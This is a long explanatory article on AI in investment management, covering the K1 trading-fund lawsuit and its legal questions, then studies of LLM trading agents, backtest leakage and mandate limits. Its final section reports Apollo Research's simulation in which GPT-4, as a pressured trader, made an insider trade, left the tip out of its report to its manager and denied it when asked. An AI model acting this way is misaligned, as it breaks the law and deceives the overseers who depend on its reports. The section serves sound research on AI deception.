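Costa told Li about the planned fund over lunch in Dubai on 19 March 2017, according to Financial Advisor's *Who to take to court when a robot loses your fortune*, a longer version of Beardsworth and Kumar's story. K1, developed by the Austrian company 42.cx, would scan news and social media to gauge investors' mood and predict the price of US stock futures. It would then send orders to a broker and adjust its strategy as it learned. Li wrote to Costa that the fund "is exactly my kind of thing". VWM wanted trading without human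 intervention to remove emotion and bias, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which was written after a review of the court papers.

Over the next few months, Costa showed Li simulations in which K1 earned double-digit returns. Tyndaris said it had tested the system extensively, both on past data and live. The two sides later disagreed about how thorough the backtesting had been.

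Li put in $250 million of his own cash, and borrowing from Citigroup brought the account to $2.5 billion. Trading began on 19 December 2017, and the plan was to increase the account to about $5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*.

### Who controlled the trades

Under the agreement, Tyndaris was to base its investment decisions solely on K1's signals. But a signal that investors are optimistic does not determine how many futures to buy or when to sell them. Li, Tyndaris and Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, gave different accounts of who made these decisions, either to the court or to Financial Advisor.

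| Question | Li | Tyndaris | Mattes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When would K1 trade? | At the best times during the day | On a single morning signal at first, with multiple signals as a later ambition | Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on signals |
| Who would set the stop-loss? | K1, every day | People | Not K1 |
| Who would decide to exit? | – | – | K1 gave a signal that Tyndaris could use |

A stop-loss is a preset price at which a broker sells to limit losses if the price falls. According to Simmons & Simmons' summary of the arrangement, K1 was to set the stop-losses itself, which matches Li's account. The firm does not say which document this comes from. Mattes had a reason to distance himself from the losses, but if he was right, K1 supplied forecasts and Tyndaris kept much of the decision authority, which was the opposite of what VWM wanted.

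### The loss of 14 February 2018

On the morning of 14 February, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures through Goldman Sachs, predicting that the index would rise. The index fell after new data showed US inflation rising faster than expected. The fall triggered a 1.4% stop-loss, and the account lost $20.5 million. The index rebounded within hours. Li's lawyers called the stop-loss threshold "crude and inappropriate".

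A 1.4% fall on $1.5 billion is $21 million, so the stop-loss seems to have worked at the level someone had set. The parties disagreed about whether 1.4% was sensible and whether K1 should have chosen the level. Li claimed Costa had promised that K1 would use its "deep-learning capability" to set a suitable level each day, based on factors such as volatility, which Costa denied.

Volatility matters because a fixed stop-loss is much easier to hit in a turbulent market. If prices move randomly with no trend, the chance of hitting it on a given day is about

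P = 2 × Φ(−b / σ)

where b is the distance to the stop-loss, σ is the standard deviation of daily returns, and Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below a given value. The figures below are illustrative.

| Position | Daily volatility | Stop-loss | Chance of hitting it | Loss if hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1 day in 200 | $21 million |
| $1.5 billion | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1 day in 3 | $21 million |
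| $1.5 billion | 1.5% | 4.2% | 1 day in 200 | $63 million |
| $0.5 billion | 1.5% | 4.2% | 1 day in 200 | $21 million |

Markets had become turbulent in early February 2018, when bets on calm markets suddenly unwound, according to Bloomberg. This supports Li's argument that the stop-loss threshold should have depended on volatility. But widening the stop-loss without cutting the position could have cost him a quarter of his cash in one day, so a cautious manager would have done both. It is unclear who chose the size of the position. Financial Advisor attributes the $1.5 billion order to K1, while Mattes said the system only generated signals.

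Because the account used borrowed money, a modest market move caused a large loss for Li. The $20.5 million loss was 0.8% of the $2.5 billion account but 8% of his own cash.

### Two claims and a settlement

The account lost about $22 million in total, more than 90% of it on 14 February. VWM demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading, and Li withdrew his money that month.

Tyndaris sued VWM for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented K1's capabilities. Financial Advisor reports that Tyndaris's lawyers denied that Costa had exaggerated and said he had never guaranteed a profit. Tyndaris could have won its fees without showing that K1 had traded well, since a manager can usually charge a management fee in a losing year. But if VWM had persuaded the court to rescind (undo) the contract, Tyndaris could have lost its claim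 to the fees.

Collyer Bristow does not report the terms of the settlement. Both sides faced an expensive trial with uncertain evidence, so the settlement is not a reason to think either would have lost.

### Misrepresentation and simulated returns

To win damages for misrepresentation under English law, VWM had to prove that Tyndaris made a false statement of fact, that the statement helped persuade VWM to sign, and that VWM lost money as a result. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, Tyndaris would then be liable unless it showed that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. Only a claim of fraud would also require proof that Tyndaris knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

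The clearest factual claim was the allegation by Li's lawyers that Costa had linked the people behind K1 to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mattes told Beardsworth and Kumar that none of his advisers had worked on Deep Blue. One adviser, Vladimir Arlazarov, had developed a Soviet chess program called Kaissa in the 1960s, but he said he had given only general advice and had not worked on K1 itself. If Costa made the Deep Blue claim, it would have been easy to disprove. It would have been harder to establish whether the claim influenced Li, who seems to have been attracted mainly by the idea of automation.

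The simulated returns are harder to classify. A manager who shows a client a chart in which K1 would have earned 15% a year arguably makes some factual claims, without promising that K1 will earn that much again. One is that someone ran the program on the stated data and got these results, and another is that the tested program is essentially the one that will trade. A court might also find an implied claim that the manager took reasonable care to avoid errors such as look-ahead leakage. VWM could have disproved any of these claims by examining the code and data, whatever K1 went on to earn.

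A backtest can also be misleading without look-ahead leakage. Suppose it uses only the prices at the start and end of each day. If the index falls 1.4% during a day and then recovers to finish 1% higher, the backtest records a 1% gain, while a live account with a 1.4% stop-loss loses 1.4%. Five such days a year would make the simulated return 12 percentage points too high. The prices Tyndaris used are not publicly known, but VWM's experts would have looked for this sort of discrepancy because the market reversed sharply on 14 February.

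A false record is not enough on its own for a misrepresentation claim. In SK Shipping v Capital VLCC, a shipping case decided later in 2020, the Commercial Court found that shipowners had misrepresented a vessel's recent speed and performance, according to Watson Farley & Williams. The charterer still lost on this point because the figures had not induced it to sign. It had also affirmed the contract, and so lost any right to rescind. Li could have faced a similar argument, because he complained to Costa in one message that K1 took adverse moves "on the chin, hoping that it won't strike stop loss". If he wrote this before 14 February and kept the account open, Tyndaris could have argued that he already knew how K1 traded and had accepted it.

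More recent cases have clarified how an investor must show that a statement influenced their decision. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, a High Court judge held in 2024 that someone who relies on an express statement must show they read or heard it. A client who had met the salesman could easily show this, but one who bought a fund without reading its documents would find it harder. According to Hausfeld's *Commercial disputes year in review 2025*, the Privy Council ruled in 2025 that a claimant need not have been consciously aware of a representation at the time, as long as it caused a false belief that played "a real and substantial part" in the decision. The ruling does not bind English courts but is likely to influence them.

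An investor can win such a claim when the false statement is specific. Solicitors Journal's *Candy Ventures SARL v Aaqua BV* reports that the High Court awarded an investment firm about £4.6 million after a start-up deceived it about investments by Apple and LVMH.

### Breach of contract and negligence

To prove breach of contract, VWM would have to show that Tyndaris broke a term of the agreement and that the breach caused a loss. If the agreement required K1 to set a new stop-loss every day and a person set it instead, the breach would be easy to prove. But VWM would also have to show that K1 would have set the stop-loss at a level that avoided the loss.

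The measure of damages also differs. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put investors where they would have been had they never signed, so VWM could have sought roughly the $22 million it lost. Damages for breach of contract aim to put them where they would have been had the manager kept its promise. If the promised stop-loss had been wide enough to keep the position open, and the futures had ended the day 1% above the purchase price, the account would have gained $15 million instead of losing $20.5 million, a difference of $35.5 million. But VWM would have had to prove that K1 would have set the wider stop-loss and that nobody would have sold earlier.

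Negligence requires a duty of care, conduct below the standard of a reasonably competent manager, and a resulting loss. CMS Law-Now's *Investment managers* (2015), discussing SPL v Arch, explains that a manager can owe duties in contract, in negligence and as a fiduciary at the same time. Simmons & Simmons adds that clients may hold a manager responsible for a system the manager bought or licensed from someone else.

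VWM could have alleged that K1 was negligently designed, for instance with a fixed stop-loss in a volatile market, or negligently supervised. Negligent supervision would be harder to argue, because VWM had asked for trading with no human intervention, and a manager who overrode K1 on a hunch would have gone against that request. But statistical agencies announce the release dates of inflation figures in advance, and a rule that halves every position before each release involves no emotion. A court could reasonably expect a manager to set such rules, or at least consider them, even for a fully automated account.

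A loss alone proves none of these claims. Suppose K1 predicted the market's direction correctly on 55% of its trades, which would make it a very good system. Over 30 trades, it would still be wrong more often than right about 23% of the time. The account was open for only 39 US trading days before the money was gone, and K1 did not trade on some of those days. A bad system could also have made money over so short a period, but any false claims Tyndaris made about it would still have been misrepresentations.

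### The black box and the evidence

Journalists presented the case as a test of who is responsible when nobody can explain a computer's decisions. K1 itself could not be sued, because a computer has no legal personality, but Tyndaris had signed the contract, chosen to use the system and charged for it. NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?* calls Tyndaris the obvious candidate and also considers Costa and the developer, 42.cx. A claim against 42.cx would have been harder, since VWM's contract was with Tyndaris and English law restricts negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract.

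A manager might argue that an AI system's independent decision breaks the chain of causation between the manager's conduct and the loss. Simmons & Simmons thought this argument was unlikely to persuade a court in the short term. It is weak when the manager sold the system as independent, because an unpredictable trade is the kind of risk that a stop-loss and other limits exist to contain.

Opacity matters more when the parties try to prove what happened, but VWM could have settled many disputed facts without understanding K1's calculations. Order records would show how often it traded, configuration logs should show whether a person or a program entered 1.4%, and emails could show what Costa told Li. Experts would have needed the system mainly for counterfactual questions, such as what stop-loss a more sophisticated program would have chosen. They might have been able to answer some of these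 by rerunning K1 on the same data, if Tyndaris and 42.cx had kept the right version.

An opaque system can hurt the manager as well as the investor, because a manager who has to show reasonable grounds for its claims will struggle if it cannot explain how the system works. In 2026, Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* made a related point about SKAT v Solo Capital, a case about whether someone can deceive an automated system. It said that a business claiming a fraudster deceived its AI tool will need to explain the tool's design to show that the tool relied on the false information.

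### Questions the settlement left open

Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the simulated returns misrepresented K1, how much supervision Tyndaris owed a client who wanted no supervision, or whether an unforeseeable decision by a learning system could limit a manager's liability. According to Collyer Bristow, no UK court had answered the questions the case raised as of August 2025. The later English cases on misrepresentation and deceived systems do not concern losses made by a trading system.

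The closest decision on automated trading comes from Singapore and predates the settlement. In B2C2 v Quoine, a judge decided how the law of mistake applied to trades made by computer programs. Because the program was "largely deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always gave the same result, he looked at what its programmer knew and intended when writing it. Simmons & Simmons notes that the answer could differ for a system that learns and acts in ways its programmers did not determine. K1 was supposed to adjust its strategy as it learned, so an English judge might have had to decide that question.

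The K1 dispute also raised the problem of misrepresentation by chatbots. Karishma Paroha, a product liability lawyer, asked in 2019 what would happen to misrepresentation claims once chatbots replaced human salespeople. A Canadian tribunal dealt with such a claim in Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. According to Collyer Bristow, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind English courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to a fund whose chatbot exaggerated a backtest.

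## AI agents managing test portfolios: reported returns and enforced limits

Researchers can design an experiment to establish the kind of facts contested in the K1 dispute by writing down the instructions, logging every decision and controlling the data. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for LLM agents. The agent manages a simulated $1 million portfolio of S&P 500 shares, receives new market data every five minutes, and cannot borrow or bet against shares. Besides the return, OpenPM reports the agent's trading costs, whether it had access to information from the future, and whether the portfolio stayed within its mandate.

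*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading agents and found that only 50 reported splitting their data in time order and 47 reported explicit trading costs.

### How OpenPM controls information and costs

Like Bridgewater's database, OpenPM records when each piece of information became available and withholds it from the agent until then. If a retailer's results for the quarter to 31 January reach the SEC at 4:05 p.m. on 5 March, the agent cannot use them in a decision at 3 p.m. that day. The agent receives news after a 30-minute delay. It receives returns and other derived figures but not share prices, which makes it harder for a model to identify a company from a price in its training text.

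The agent buys at the ask (the lowest price a seller will accept) and sells at the bid (the highest price a buyer will pay). If the bid is $99.98 and the ask is $100.02, buying $50,000 of shares costs about $10 more than it would at the midpoint. Cai and colleagues call their returns upper bounds because OpenPM does not model market impact, the tendency of a large order to push the price against the buyer.

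### Turning a mandate into limits

A user can state the mandate as one of three words, each of which has fixed limits.

| Mandate | Most in one company | Most companies | Minimum cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | None |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | Not stated |

A user can also write a description, such as "a cautious retiree", which a language model converts into the same kind of limits, with a confidence score. If the confidence is low or the description contradicts itself, the software flags the problem and applies the balanced limits. These are a poor default for a cautious client because they allow twice as much in one company as the conservative mandate and don't require the portfolio to hold any cash. It would be safer to apply the tightest limits, or to wait until a person has clarified the mandate.

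Suppose a client writes, "Never put more than 5% of my money in one company." The software can store this as

w ≤ 0.05 for every company

where w is the company's share of the portfolio. The $1 million portfolio already holds $50,000 of Intel, and the model proposes raising this to 7%, which would require buying another $20,000. A checking program lowers the target to 5%, which leaves nothing to buy, so the order never reaches the market. If the portfolio held only $30,000 of Intel, the program would allow $20,000 of the proposed $40,000 purchase. The model's arguments for buying Intel make no difference, because the program only compares numbers.

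The program can enforce only what was translated into limits. The three sets of limits include no cap on any one industry, so a portfolio with 5% in each of 18 chipmakers and 10% in cash would count as conservative. A portfolio entirely in cash would also pass. Cai and colleagues left Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash out of their results because it kept essentially everything in cash, even when they gave it strongly favourable evidence. Its portfolio broke no limit but would not have suited a client who wanted to own shares.

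### What the models decide and what fixed code decides

The researchers also built a reference agent that divides the work between language models and ordinary programs. First, a program narrows the S&P 500 to at most 50 shares that are easy to trade. Six language-model "analysts" then score each share from −1 to 1 and state their confidence. Each uses a different kind of evidence: price patterns, market conditions, company events, news, the types of announcement a company has filed, or the text of its reports. A program combines the scores:

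combined score = sum of (confidence × score) / sum of confidences

If one analyst gives +0.9 with a confidence of 0.9 and another gives −0.3 with a confidence of 0.3, the combined score is +0.6.

Another model, the constructor, proposes how much of each share to hold. It receives the analysts' separate scores but normally not the combined one. A program called the critic then drops holdings beyond the permitted number, trims any that exceed a cap and scales the portfolio to fit the remaining limits. The models therefore make most of the decisions, but the critic prevents the final portfolio from breaking the limits.

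In the main experiment, the critic never had to correct a breach of the mandate. The constructors proposed 90 portfolios under the balanced limits, and none held more than 20 companies or put more than 10% in any one, although 24 had a holding of exactly 10%. The critic trimmed 37 portfolios under a separate cap, which depends on how easily each share trades and which the models could not see directly. The two weakest models proposed 33 of those 37.

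Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, also found that agents follow simple numerical rules. Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, lowered the agent's average holding of shares by 30 percentage points, with a drop in all six comparisons. But a model that obeys a loose limit in 90 portfolios may still break a tighter one, or the same one after months of trading. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the critic, which costs almost nothing to run.

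### OpenPM's returns

To separate the analysts' contribution from the constructor's, the researchers froze the analysts' scores and gave identical copies to five constructors. They used two models as analysts and ran each three times. Each constructor bought a portfolio once, on 2 March 2026, and held it until 1 May (44 trading days). In a separate test, each constructor could change its portfolio every day. The returns below are net of the bid–ask spread and use the full pool of 50 shares.

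| Constructor | Buy once, DeepSeek analysts | Buy once, GPT-5 analysts | Trade daily, DeepSeek analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4% | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.2% | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.1% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Equal amounts of the top-scoring shares | 8.0% | 7.2% | – |
| S&P 500 fund | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

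Four of the five constructors beat the simple method of buying equal amounts of the top-scoring shares when GPT-5 was the analyst, but none did when DeepSeek was. Better analysis raised the DeepSeek constructor's return by almost nine percentage points, so Cai and colleagues advise spending money on the analysts first. In the daily test, the constructors traded between 22 and 44 times the value of the portfolio in two months. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini beat the S&P 500 fund before costs but trailed it after costs.

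Intel stock produced much of the difference in returns between models. In one run, the GPT-5 constructor put 8.5% of the portfolio in Intel and made $104,000 on it, out of a total profit of $110,000. Intel's price must have more than doubled, while the rest of the portfolio earned less than 1% in a market that rose 5.8%. GPT-4o mini used the same scores but left Intel out and gained 0.7%. In the one run where it bought Intel, it gained 13.1%.

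The record is also very short. The highest Sharpe ratio in the buy-once test was 2.81, which over 44 of the year's roughly 252 trading days gives a t-statistic of

2.81 × √(44/252) ≈ 1.2

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best ratio of the five models in the daily test, but its 4.32 gives 1.8, still short of 2. GPT-5 came first in both buy-once tests and last in the daily one. The researchers had also refined their prompts on data that overlapped with the test period. They present the returns as a way to compare parts of the system and do not claim to have proven that it can beat the market.

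### How look-ahead leakage inflates a backtest

Cai and colleagues could have run a much longer test by simulating the past 20 years, but the models' training text covers most of that period. A model that has learned that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023 is more likely to buy them in a simulation of January 2023, and it can justify the purchase with the evidence it is allowed to use. The gain then looks like skill in the backtest. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) notes that checking the data feed cannot reveal this error, because the information is in the model's weights.

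Wang tested how much GPT-5.6 Luna had retained about past share price movements by giving it no market data and asking how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, a result that could be due to chance.

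*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) measured the effect on returns. Agents traded five large technology shares over two six-month periods, one covered by the models' training text and one after it. The paper also tested Pitinf models, whose training data stops in January 2020, and some simple trading rules. The table shows how many percentage points each return was above or below the return from buying and holding the five shares.

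| Model or rule | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The ordinary models' advantage fell by 15 to 22 points after the period covered by their training data. Leakage probably explains much of this drop, since the Pitinf models did not decline. But random trading, which cannot benefit from leakage, also did 10 points worse in the second period. With only five shares and two periods, some of the drop may reflect different market conditions.

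*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a more controlled comparison. It used small language models to judge news headlines and built portfolios from the results. Some models were trained only on text from before each test year, and others were also trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 in one pair of models, from 3.20 to 3.65 in another and from 0.86 to 1.46 in a third. A fourth family of models showed no such pattern. Memory helps a model less in judging whether a headline is good news than in choosing among famous companies, which may explain why the effect was smaller than the one Benhenda found.

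An agent does not always profit from what its model has retained from training. Wang tested six small and mid-size models in 91 runs through the US markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026, with names and dates hidden in some runs. No run had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain. In the simulated crash of 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A trader who knew what was coming would have sold at the peak and bought at the bottom. Leakage can add 20 points to one backtest and nothing to another, so an investor cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

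The leading models of late 2026 also failed to beat a simple benchmark. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine of them write strategies for Chinese shares using results from 2022 and 2023, then tested one final strategy from each on 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio split equally among all the shares, even though the models' training text probably covered 2024.

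Leakage can also come from documents, as it did in the AIA Forecaster study. In one of Wang's examples, a rule buys a share for a day after a headline about good results and bets against it after a headline about bad ones. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the simulated trades used news that had not yet been published. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

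None of the remedies is complete. Researchers can hide names and dates, much as Numerai does, but a model may still recognise a company from its circumstances. They can train a model only on older text, but these models are usually much weaker than the leading ones. They can limit tests to dates after the training data ends, as Cai and colleagues did, but this leaves little data and relies on the developer's stated cutoff. Models sometimes produce facts from after that cutoff, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7's stated cutoff is January 2026, only a month or two before the OpenPM test began.

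### Models trading real money

A live contest avoids leakage, but it can still use simulated money. One that began in November 2025 gave each agent a simulated $10,000 to trade US shares (*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, 2026). Trading with real money also tests whether an agent can buy and sell at the prices it sees.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on prediction markets from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, bought contracts on events such as election results, the weather and economic figures, and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. On Kalshi, a US exchange, their returns ranged from −16.0% to −30.8%.

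Software rejected any trade that would put more than 15% of an account into one market or spend more than the account held, so no model could lose everything on one bet or go into debt. But two failed maximum-size positions would cost 30%, about as much as the worst model lost. Preventing a loss of that size would have required a limit on the whole account, such as a rule that stops all trading after a 10% fall.

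The ranking of the six models could easily be due to luck. If they were all equally good and chance moved each result by about six percentage points, the best and worst would typically finish 15 points apart, which is the gap Zhang and colleagues observed. Nine independent even-money bets of 2% of the account would be enough to produce that six-point variation. Running each model several times would help to separate skill from luck, but a live contest cannot be rerun over the same days. In Wang's simulations, two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed finished 5.2 points apart on average.

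Luck is a less convincing explanation for all six losing money, although they faced the same markets and may have made similar mistakes. The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, another exchange, where they traded for the last four weeks and could search for their own markets. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the two platforms work, but the shorter period may also have reduced the losses. Neither result is much evidence of how the models would perform with shares. A prediction contract can become worthless overnight, and its holder does not benefit from the kind of general market rise that supplied much of the return in OpenPM.

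### The self-driving portfolio

Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, propose a much larger delegation, in which 44 agents would take over deciding how a pension fund or endowment divides its money among shares, bonds and other assets. All three authors co-founded Altbridge, so they are not neutral judges of it. They first posted the paper in April and revised it in September.

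One agent assesses the economy, and others estimate the return and risk of 18 asset classes. Another 21 agents each build a portfolio using a different method, then review one another's work and vote. A "chief investment officer" agent combines the proposals and writes a memo for the institution's board. The agents write and interpret text, while ordinary code does the calculations.

People write the investment policy statement, the mandate that institutions already use for human managers. The agents may not break its hard limits, but they may depart from its soft ones if they explain why. The researchers ran the system once, in March 2026.

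| Policy | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 18 approved asset classes | Hard | Met |
| Returns within 6% tracking error of a 60/40 share and bond portfolio | Hard | 2.4% |
| Volatility of 8–12% | Soft | 7.5% |
| No fall of more than 25% from a peak | Soft | 25.6% in a simulation of 1996–2026 |
| Return 3–4 points above inflation | Soft | 6.9% expected, before inflation |

The agents missed two soft limits, and the memo is supposed to report such misses to the board. Some limits have to be soft, because a program can cap each holding at 5% but cannot guarantee a maximum loss, which depends on the market. The system could, however, have rejected any portfolio with estimated volatility below 8%. Ang and colleagues argue that investment committees treat such ranges as guides in practice. Treating them as guides gives the agents more discretion than OpenPM's critic allows and makes the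 board's response more important.

The vote had little visible effect on the final portfolio. The agents ranked maximum diversification first, but the chief investment officer agent gave that method a weight of only 3.1%. It gave the largest weight, 11.1%, to the method ranked 19th, and 2.7% to the one ranked last. Ang and colleagues say this is intentional, because the vote exposes disagreements and errors while the final step favours portfolios close to the average. But a board member who reads about 42 reviews and a vote could easily overestimate how much the debate shaped the result. If all the agents use the same underlying model, they may share its mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that the 21 methods could then amount to one hidden bet.

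People write the policy and also approve or reject the recommendation. Ang and colleagues worry that a committee will approve memos without thinking, and suggest requiring it to record a response to every missed target. The memos are only as useful as the agents' explanations, and language models can misstate their reasons. According to a commentary from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, AI systems are least reliable when markets are under the most stress. At those times, a committee used to approving routine memos would have to notice that the latest one is different.

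The design also includes a "meta agent" that compares past forecasts with results and rewrites the other agents' code and instructions. It cannot edit the policy statement, and a person must approve any change above a set size. Smaller changes can still add up, so an institution would need to compare the live code and instructions with the approved versions, a check that Two Sigma lacked.

The March run showed that the agents can turn a policy into a documented portfolio, but it did not test whether the portfolio is any good. The agents' portfolio had a smaller simulated fall than the 60/40 portfolio (25.6% against 34.3%), but it also held fewer shares, which would reduce the loss in any case. Ang and colleagues say that only live results can show whether the process performs better than human committees. The claims about better oversight are also untested, because no board took part in the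 run.

### Where a mandate can go wrong between client and system

Ang and colleagues start from a finished policy statement, and OpenPM's critic starts from a finished set of limits. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) examines how the client's wishes become such a statement or set of limits. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, so a wealth manager who uses AI is both the client's agent and the AI system's principal.

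The mandate passes through three steps. The client tells the manager about their circumstances (disclosure), the manager turns this into instructions (translation), and the system acts on them (execution). Kurz and colleagues measure the loss at each step by scoring decisions against what the client and manager had really agreed. Suppose the best possible decision scores 10, the best decision given what the client disclosed scores 7, the best decision under the manager's instructions scores 6, and the system's decision also scores 6. The loss is then three points at disclosure, one at translation and none at execution.

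One example shows why a better model cannot make up for information the client leaves out. An entrepreneur has €4 million to invest and may owe a payment within a year. If the payment is €0.2 million, a portfolio with €1.2 million in easily sold assets is best. If it is €1.8 million, only a portfolio with €2 million in such assets will do. A client who does not mention the amount gives the system the same information in both cases, so no system can be sure of choosing the best portfolio. It has to ask for the amount or hold its recommendation until someone provides it.

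The researchers simulated eight decisions for four invented clients and introduced one error at a time.

| Error | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The client's future payments left out | Disclosure | 2 of 8 decisions left too little cash |
| The manager's costs and staff limits left out | Translation | 2 of 8 needed more supervision than the manager had |
| Too little weight on the client's interests | Translation | 4 of 8 changed, all still within the limits |

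The system followed its instructions correctly every time. The last error is the hardest to detect because a program like OpenPM's critic would approve all four altered decisions.

Execution was also reliable when language models carried it out. In a separate test with complete rules and calculators, a model reached the correct decision in all 32 cases, whichever of three styles of instruction it received. In another set of tasks requiring 42 decisions, a single agent got 30 right on the first attempt and a team of agents got 22. Both got all 42 right only after the researchers had improved the software the agents used. The team cost 2.6 times as much to run as the single agent, and an ordinary program also got all 42 right with no model costs. These tasks were much narrower than the ones Ang and colleagues gave to 44 agents, but the results are a reason to test whether each additional agent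 improves performance.

Kurz and colleagues also propose that the manager should state how much weight its own interests receive:

score = λ × client's value + (1 − λ) × manager's value

The system would first exclude any option that breaks the law or the mandate, then choose the one with the highest score. In six of the eight decisions, it chose a more expensive service than the one best for the client. This cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264 and earned the manager between €3,062 and €10,381. The researchers argue that a manager's interests affect the service anyway, such as through the options it offers, and that writing down the weight λ at least lets a reviewer see the trade-off. But an adviser with a duty of loyalty might struggle to justify any λ below 1. No real client or manager took part, so it is unknown whether clients or reviewers would use such a number well.

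A mandate can also pass through all three steps intact and still lead to a bad result. When the researchers applied 2022 exchange rates and bond yields to the decisions, clients were on average €77,967 worse off than if they had held cash, while managers earned €8,816 more. The instructions were based on yields rising by at most 1.5 percentage points, but they rose by almost three.

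## A simulated trading agent that hid its reasons

OpenPM and similar tests score an agent on what it buys. A 2023 experiment also examined what an agent told its manager about a trade. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how they had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a trader under pressure and gave it an illegal tip. Members of a British government taskforce demonstrated the experiment at the UK's AI safety summit that November, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) explains that everything took place in a simulation, so GPT-4 moved no real money.

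### What GPT-4 did

GPT-4 played Alpha, a system that managed shares for a fictional firm called WhiteStone. It could ask an analysis tool for recommendations, message colleagues, or trade. It learned from one email that the firm was struggling and needed to make money, and from another about an unannounced merger. If GPT-4 traded, it had to tell its manager, Amy, what information it had used, and the prompt contained no instruction to lie.

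According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *GPT-4 Wouldn't Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, the researchers sampled 300 responses, and GPT-4 bought the tipped shares in about 75% of them. It left the tip out of its report to Amy in about 78% of those cases. When the researchers then asked whether it had known about the merger beforehand, it denied this about 88% of the time. About half of all runs (75% × 78% × 88%) therefore ended with an illegal trade, a misleading report and a denial.

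Some of the reasoning GPT-4 wrote before acting included a plan to "avoid any reference to the insider information" in its message to Amy. Hogg (2023) reported in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* that GPT-4 at first declined to trade in the version shown at the summit. After further messages about the firm's survival, it wrote that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk".

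The researchers also varied the pressure and the instructions. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Version | Traded on the tip | Of those trades, tip left out of the report | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| Prompt discouraged illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| No pressure at all | 0% | – | 0% |

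The instruction prevented most of the illegal trades, but GPT-4 still hid nearly all of those it made. The figures are less certain where trades were rare, because 8% of 300 runs would be only 24 trades.

### Was the result an artefact of the set-up?

The researchers wrote everything that happened before GPT-4's decision, including earlier trades and the reasons for them, such as "The risk is acceptable and the potential profit is substantial." A language model tends to continue in the manner of the text it receives, so the script may have encouraged the trade. The version without pressure supports this, since GPT-4 never traded on the tip there. But poor results and a manager who needs profits are ordinary conditions at a fund, so a model that behaves well only without them is of limited use. The experiment can't be used to estimate how often this would happen at a real firm, where illegal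 tips are rarer and less likely to arrive when they would be most useful.

The result also depended on details. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy got language models to break financial rules, but only after failed attempts to reproduce the trading part of Apollo's experiment. They did not test whether the models lied about doing so.

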